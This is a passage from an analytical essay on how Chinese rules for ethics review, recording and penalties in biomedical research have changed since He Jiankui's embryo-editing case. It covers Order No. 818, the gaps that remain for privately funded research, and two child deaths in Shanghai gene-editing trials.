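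The remaining difference is timing. The regulation sets no deadline for the evaluation and does not require the hospital to wait for the result. The ministry's approval becomes compulsory only when a technique moves from research into ordinary treatment. This may be acceptable in many trials, since stopping early limits the harm, but it is not acceptable with an edited embryo, because stopping the study after implantation does not undo the edit. Lei's distinction still matters a great deal for such research.

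### Exemptions and speed

Zhang and Lei also criticise Article 32 of the Life Sciences Measures, which exempts some research from ethics review. The exemptions cover lawfully obtained public data, observation of public behaviour without interfering with it, anonymised data, existing biological samples used within the original consent, and cell lines from biobanks used as the provider allows. Work on samples and cell lines loses the exemption if it involves embryos, reproductive cloning or heritable gene editing. Zhang and Lei accept that hospitals and universities have codes of conduct to keep exempt research in check for now, but they worry about what happens as research moves outside such institutions.

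They do not mention that the article also excludes anything that harms people or involves sensitive personal information or commercial interests. Much of what a private genetics company would want to do is therefore not exempt, and the exemptions are narrower than their essay suggests. But the article does not say who decides whether a study qualifies. A researcher who wrongly believes that a set of genomes is anonymous, or that a company's interest in it is too distant to count, could skip review without anyone checking.

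Still, some exemptions are sensible. Their stated purpose in the article is to spare researchers unnecessary work. Huang Yu, a medical geneticist at Peking University, told China Daily in 2019 that review can be slow and expensive, and that the costs usually fall on research teams with small budgets and heavy workloads. He thought scientists would be more likely to support oversight if institutions paid for it and the guidelines were clear. Exempting studies of published statistics also leaves committees more time to review riskier research, such as gene therapy trials.

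Shanghai has gone furthest in trying to save time without exempting more research. In July 2024 the city's health commission and drug regulator told hospitals to accept one set of documents for each project, hold committee meetings every two weeks in principle, and meet shorter deadlines than the national ones:

| Type of review | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary review, national rules | 30 days from acceptance |
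| Expert re-review, national rules | Usually a further 30 days |
| Emergency review, national rules | Usually 72 hours, including any expert re-review |
| Emergency review of listed AI work | Usually 36 hours for the stage before expert re-review |
| Shanghai, lead hospital | 15 working days, or 72 hours in an emergency |
| Shanghai, participating hospital | 5 working days, or 48 hours in an emergency |

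Fifteen working days is about three weeks, so the lead hospital saves only about nine days. Most of the gain comes from the other hospitals in a joint study, which can accept the lead committee's opinion and check mainly whether their own staff and equipment are suitable. This avoids a lot of repetition, but the other hospitals are then likely to miss any mistake the lead committee makes. Shanghai also made ethics review part of how it assesses public hospitals' performance. If officials measure mainly speed because it is easy to measure, committees will have a reason to approve projects without careful review. In April 2026 the city introduced further measures to improve the quality and efficiency of hospital trials.

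None of this is a strong argument against higher review of dangerous work. The two reviews of a listed project now take roughly 60 days, and a third at the same pace would bring the total to about 90. That wait would be a nuisance for a routine drug trial but short for the first attempt to change a child's genes. Shanghai lets hospitals send high-risk projects to the city's ethics committee, but this is optional and replaces the hospital's review instead of adding to it.

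### The 2018 protocol under today's rules

Suppose a team brings He Jiankui's protocol to a Chinese hospital today and honestly describes its plan to edit embryos for HIV resistance and implant them.

A protocol to implant edited embryos should fail before any committee discusses its merits. Health ministry rules from the early 2000s already forbade genetic modification of human embryos for reproduction (Xue and Shang, 2022, *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*). Order No. 818 counts the implantation of edited embryos as clinical research (Art. 8) and bars clinical research with prohibited technologies (Art. 9). It also requires laboratory and animal evidence that the technique is safe and effective, a top-grade hospital (Art. 11), and a lead investigator who is a senior licensed doctor based there (Art. 13). He Jiankui, a university biophysicist, would not have met the last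 requirement.

If the hospital's scientific and ethics committees approved the protocol anyway, the hospital would have to file it with the ministry, whose evaluators would almost certainly notice the problem. The ministry would be less certain to act before the first implantation, for the reason given above.

Expert re-review might never cover the implantation of an edited embryo. Item 3 of the list includes only basic research on embryos, presumably because implanting them was already illegal. A team that planned to edit embryos and study them in a dish, within the 14 days that Chinese rules allow, would need approval from the outside panel. If the team then secretly implanted one, the panel would have approved only the laboratory study, and the next follow-up might be six months away.

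Suppose the team forges the hospital's approval, as the court found He Jiankui had done. If it submits the true protocol with the forged papers, the evaluators should stop the study because of its content. But if it also disguises the protocol, perhaps as ordinary fertility treatment for couples with HIV, the ministry would be evaluating a harmless study instead of the real one. Order No. 818 requires the hospital to submit accurate documents, but it does not require the ministry to ask the ethics committee whether it issued the opinion. Anyone who checked the national medical research database would discover the forgery, because the committee's entry would be missing.

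The easiest course for a determined team is to file nothing. The ministry evaluates only the studies that hospitals have recorded, so a secret one never reaches it. Discovery would then depend on a local inspection, a whistleblower or a suspicious partner. Article 23 helps a little, because a hospital that asks another institution for technical support, cells or help with recruitment must tell it the purpose of the study and whether the hospital has recorded it. A fertility clinic could compare the answer with the ministry's published list, but the regulation does not require it to. Requiring clinics to make that check before they transfer any embryo from a research project would be a very small burden, and it would use the register much as Lei and her co-authors intended.

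The ban may not be permanent. Zhai, who helped write China's ethics guidelines on human genome editing research, said that one aim was to "leave an opening" for future clinical research on germline editing, according to BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines*. If the government allowed such research without changing Order No. 818, a hospital's own committees could approve the first legal trial, and the ministry's evaluation might come after the first pregnancy had begun.

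## Giving the rules legal force and holding people to account

He Jiankui broke several Chinese rules on research ethics, but the Shenzhen court sent him to prison for illegal medical practice, which under Article 336 of the Criminal Law means practising medicine without a licence. In the Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*, Lei and Renzong Qiu (2020) explain that the court had little else to convict him of, because editing embryos with an unproven technique violated administrative regulations and ethical norms but was not a crime. A clinical trial can count as a medical activity, however, and neither He Jiankui nor his accomplices had a medical licence.

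Lei and Qiu call it "ridiculous" to reduce the case to practising medicine without a licence, and they are right to object. If a licensed fertility doctor had done the same thing, Article 336 would not have applied, though the children would have been no safer. Lei and Qiu are less convincing when they praise the court for listing the ethical violations in its judgment, which it may have done to fill the legal gap. A criminal court should not punish conduct that no law has made a crime, so it was the legislature's job to fill the gap.

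Liao and colleagues list four sets of rules that He Jiankui violated, including the 2016 Measures, and write that these were only ministry rules or lesser documents, without adequate binding force or penalties. They want administrative, civil and criminal penalties, coordinated with the Civil Code, the Criminal Law and the Biosecurity Law, and legal remedies for injured participants. The Nature commentary also called for tougher penalties, but neither paper offers evidence that these would have deterred He Jiankui. The forged approval suggests that he was relying on not getting caught. If so, a better chance of detection might have mattered more than a longer sentence.

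### Where each rule ranks

The national legislature passes laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries issue ministry rules. "Normative documents", such as notices and guidelines, rank below these. Rank matters mainly because the Administrative Penalty Law ties it to the penalties each instrument can create. A State Council regulation can create heavy fines and bans, while a ministry rule can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A normative document cannot create any penalty. It can require that violations be punished "according to law", but officials must then find a law, regulation or ministry rule that penalises the same conduct.

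| Instrument | Rank | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | Law | January 2021 |
| Criminal Law, amended to cover edited embryos | Law | March 2021 |
| Order No. 818 | State Council regulation | May 2026 |
| 2016 Measures | Ministry rule | December 2016 |
| Life Sciences Measures | Normative document | February 2023 |
| Science and Technology Measures | Normative document | December 2023 |

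The main rules on ethics review now cover more research but have a lower legal rank than before. The health ministry issued the 2016 Measures as a ministerial order, while the Life Sciences Measures and the Science and Technology Measures both came as notices. The State Council consented to the Life Sciences Measures, which gives them political weight but does not make them a State Council regulation. Zhang and Lei overstate their legal status by describing them as national legislation.

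It is also unclear whether the Life Sciences Measures replaced the 2016 Measures. They contain no repeal clause, and they were issued as a notice, which cannot normally repeal a ministerial order like the 2016 Measures. Peking University's medical ethics committee lists both among its governing documents. A hospital can usually satisfy both by following the stricter rule. In a committee of eight, for example, a decision requires four votes under the 2016 Measures and five under the Life Sciences Measures. The 2016 Measures never applied to universities. The institutions that the 2023 reform brought in are therefore subject only to ethics review rules that have no penalties of their own.

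The legal rank of a notice matters less in everyday work than when officials want to fine or ban someone, especially someone outside the state system. A public hospital will generally obey a notice from the health authorities whatever its rank, and its managers can lose their posts for ignoring one.

### What a violation costs

The Life Sciences Measures list violations but don't give penalty amounts, although South China Morning Post's *China’s new bioethics guideline ‘most comprehensive’ since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal* reported that they spell out administrative penalties. Under Article 46, researchers at medical institutions face punishment if they start work without approval, break the consent rules, or fail to report serious harm, submit progress reports or upload their study to the national database. Article 45 covers violations by institutions and committees, including a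 committee's failure to follow up approved research. At universities and research institutes, both articles leave violations to the department that oversees the institution.

Article 48 requires officials to publish their decisions and to enter serious violators in a national database of research misconduct. Zhang and Lei welcomed the longer list of violations, which they read as covering a researcher who fabricates a hospital's approval. The Life Sciences Measures don't name forgery, although anyone who forges an approval has started work without one. Article 47 of the Science and Technology Measures does name it, but Article 49 leaves the first investigation to the institution, which has an interest in finding little wrong. A higher authority takes over only if the institution or its head is under suspicion.

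Changes to the law filled part of the gap that Lei and Qiu had described. Article 1009 of the Civil Code requires medical research on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and not to endanger health or violate ethics. Participants can sue for damages if unlawful research injures them. A new article of the Criminal Law, Article 336-1, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal if the circumstances are serious. The sentence is up to three years, or three to seven years in especially serious cases.

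Under the new offence, it no longer matters whether the offender has a medical licence. But the ordinary maximum sentence is three years, the same as He Jiankui received. The offence also doesn't cover editing embryos that are never implanted, or gene therapy for a living child.

Order No. 818 covers clinical research much more broadly. Its main penalties are:

| Violation | Institution | People responsible |
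|---|---|---|
| Clinical research with a prohibited technique or one that raises major ethical problems (Art. 43) | Fine of 1–10 million yuan; 5-year research ban | 100,000–200,000 yuan; ban of 10 years to life |
| Research without ethics or academic approval, or without proof of safety and efficacy from earlier studies (Art. 44) | 500,000–5 million yuan; 3-year ban | 20,000–100,000 yuan; 5-year ban |
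| Not recording a study even after an order to do so (Art. 45) | 200,000–1 million yuan; 2-year ban | 10,000–50,000 yuan; 3-year ban |
| No written consent, or falsified or hidden records (Art. 46) | 100,000–500,000 yuan | 10,000–30,000 yuan; 2-year ban |
| Not reporting a serious adverse reaction even after an order to do so (Art. 48) | 20,000–50,000 yuan | None specified |

If the illegal gains reach 1 million yuan, the fine becomes 10 to 20 times the gains under Article 43 and 5 to 10 times under Article 44. Under both articles, the medical staff involved lose their licences.

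This covers most of the administrative measures Liao and colleagues asked for, at least for clinical research, but it has two weaknesses. A hospital that never records a study gets a chance to do so when officials find out, and is not fined if it then files in time. For false documents in a filing, Article 51 sets the fine at two to five times the illegal gains, with no minimum, so a study that earned nothing would bring no fine under that article. The two-year research ban would still apply, and a forged ethics approval would also violate Article 44.

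The government had considered requiring its approval before clinical research could begin. According to the drafting note to the National Health Commission's 2019 draft, provincial authorities would approve low- and medium-risk research, and the national ministry would approve high-risk research after a provincial check. The final regulation replaced those approvals with recording, so it has to rely more on punishing people afterwards.

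### Privately funded research

Zhang and Lei's complaint about private funding was fair when they made it in early 2023. Article 2 of the Life Sciences Measures applies to medical institutions, universities, research institutes "and others", but doesn't mention companies. Article 28 regulates companies through their partners. A hospital that works with a company, or gives it samples or data, must understand the whole project, put it through ethics review and set limits by contract. A company that collects its own data and works alone has no partner to make these checks.

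The Science and Technology Measures explicitly cover companies, so the remaining problem is enforcement. If a company has no government department above it, the provincial science department investigates, but the Measures themselves don't authorize that department to impose fines. The usual sanctions in public institutions are demotion, Party discipline and exclusion from state grants, none of which would worry a founder funded by investors.

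Order No. 818 covers anyone doing clinical research with new biomedical technologies in China, whoever funds it. The Chinese text does not limit the penalties in Articles 43 to 45 to medical institutions, although the English translation on Peking Union Medical College Hospital's website does. But the regulation covers only clinical research, so officials must look for another law that applies if a private company edits embryos in a dish or analyses genetic data it has bought.

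### Two deaths in Shanghai

In the summer of 2026 journalists revealed that two children had died in gene-editing trials run from Shanghai. Both trials were investigator-initiated, and so took place outside the drug-licensing system. In *Governing at speed*, Joy Zhang emphasises that the trials' institutions had authorised them. She finds these cases more worrying than He Jiankui's because the failure happened inside established institutions that were following the approval system.

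The first child was a girl known as Mei, who had a rare disorder of brain development called Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome. In 2023 her parents asked the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school, to develop a gene-editing therapy for her. The Shanghai government's investigation notice, published on 13 November 2026, sets out what followed:

- **2 January 2025:** The ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approved the trial. It had asked the researchers for more safety evidence, but approved the trial without receiving it.
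- **February 2025:** A safety study in monkeys was completed and contained warning signs. Qiu Zilong's team did not pass the results promptly to the doctor leading the trial. The parents signed the consent form on 20 February.
- **24 March 2025:** Mei received the injection. She died a week later, aged six.
- **2 April 2025:** The committee concluded that a complication of the therapy had killed her, and ordered the study to end.
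- **18 February 2026:** Nature published the team's paper, which mentioned neither the monkey safety results nor her death.

The investigators found that the consent form warned of serious complications but did not make the risk of death prominent enough. They found no fabricated data in the paper, though some methods differed from those it described.

They also found that the family had donated 5.337 million yuan, most of which went to two companies to make the viral carriers and test them in large animals. The family also gave team members about 1.06 million yuan in cash and gifts, including 900,000 yuan to Yang, a Xinhua Hospital researcher and the paper's first author. The paper did not disclose this either.

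According to an investigation by Science and Retraction Watch, quoted in CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*, the hospital had paid a modest fine after the death, but Qiu Zilong had faced no public sanction. Heavier sanctions came about four months after the investigation appeared. Qiu Zilong and Yang lost their jobs and may not take part in government science projects or awards for five years. The hospital demoted the trial's leader and the head of the ethics committee's office. The committee's chair, then also a vice-president of the hospital, received a serious warning from the Party. Local health authorities penalised two hospitals. The notice does not give the amounts or mention any criminal charges.

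The notice cites Party discipline rules, the Basic Healthcare and Health Promotion Law, and rules on public employees and research misconduct, "and others". It does not name either set of 2023 Measures. Their absence is consistent with the problem of their legal rank, although "and others" shows that the list is incomplete. The most severe personal sanctions could be imposed because the people involved worked for public institutions.

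Order No. 818 was not yet in force when Mei died. Under its Article 44, a hospital that tests a technique without adequate proof of safety now faces a fine of at least 500,000 yuan and a three-year ban from such research. The people responsible face a five-year ban from the research itself, a more relevant penalty than exclusion from grants. Article 20 also forbids charging participants and sets a fine of up to five times the amount charged. It is unclear whether this ban would cover a donation like the one Mei's family made.

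The second child was a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. He died in August 2025 after receiving a therapy from HuidaGene, a private company. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that the company, in a statement on 5 August 2026, attributed his death to acute respiratory distress during a severe immune reaction. HuidaGene's former chief executive, Alvin Luk, said he had pushed for disclosure without success. Jane Qiu's *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (2026) reports that the team did include the death in a paper in the journal Cell that October. It is unclear whether anyone has been sanctioned.

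The Shanghai findings, which came out after Joy Zhang wrote, mostly support her view that ethics committees have too little authority. A committee that asks for safety data and then approves the trial without it is a weak check. Zhang also writes that public recruitment for Mei's trial continued after the death. According to the notice, which does not mention recruitment, the committee ordered the study to end. Both accounts could be true if nobody enforced the order or closed the public listing.

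### The official case for flexibility

Chinese authorities present their aim as promoting innovation as well as preventing risk. Under Article 3 of the Science and Technology Measures, research should combine the two, and Order No. 818 gives equal weight to development and safety. The order also gives priority to applications to bring new treatments into ordinary care if they are for life-threatening diseases with no effective treatment. Even the Shanghai notice, after listing the punishments, calls for continued attention to patients whose diseases have no treatment.

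Mei's parents had tried several well-known hospitals before they approached Qiu Zilong, and a system that forbade all risky trials would offer very little to families like hers. But her case is a weak argument for flexibility, because there was time to wait for the monkey results. According to Jane Qiu, Mei's condition was mild and she was improving with ordinary therapy and special education.

A better argument for using notices is that ministries can write and revise them faster than the legislature can change a law. Lei and her co-authors wanted provisional rules that could change as knowledge grew. It makes sense to put the details of review in notices and the penalties in laws and State Council regulations. China now does roughly this for clinical research with new technologies, but much less for other research.

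### Penalties and open discussion

Zhang and Lei argue that better rules will not be enough unless Chinese researchers feel able to discuss controversial cases in public. After 2018 many people regarded He Jiankui as a national disgrace, and the subject became politically sensitive. Lei and Qiu complained in 2020 that the court had given the public nothing beyond Xinhua's report. In 2023, Zhang and Lei wrote that the details of his sentence and of the restrictions on his research with humans were still not public. By then he had left prison and was advertising a new gene therapy project to patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. His claims went largely unchallenged because there was so little public discussion.

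In February 2023 Zhang and Lei held an open meeting with He Jiankui and about 110 participants, at least 70 of them Chinese academics. He refused to discuss his past work or answer the audience's questions. Zhang and Lei report that mainstream Chinese media then publicly challenged his new project for the first time, and that he stopped marketing it online to patients as a result. This is the organisers' own account of one event, but if they are right, publicity stopped the marketing when the rules had not.

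The Shanghai notice is far more informative than anything the court published about He Jiankui, but it came only after foreign media had exposed the death. Order No. 818 would not necessarily make the next such death public. Hospitals must report serious reactions to the health ministry, and officials must publish the violations they punish, but the regulation does not require anyone to tell the public about a death.

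Heavier penalties could make concealment more attractive. A hospital that reports a death may be inspected and then fined up to 5 million yuan for having tested an unproven technique. If it doesn't report the death, the fine for the missing report is at most 50,000 yuan, and applies only if the hospital ignores an order to report. The fine for hiding the records is up to 500,000 yuan, a tenth of the maximum for the unsafe trial. Joy Zhang suggests protected spaces in which researchers can report and discuss failures. A more direct remedy would be to make the penalty for concealment at least as large as the penalty for the violation it hides, and to reduce the penalty for hospitals that report promptly.
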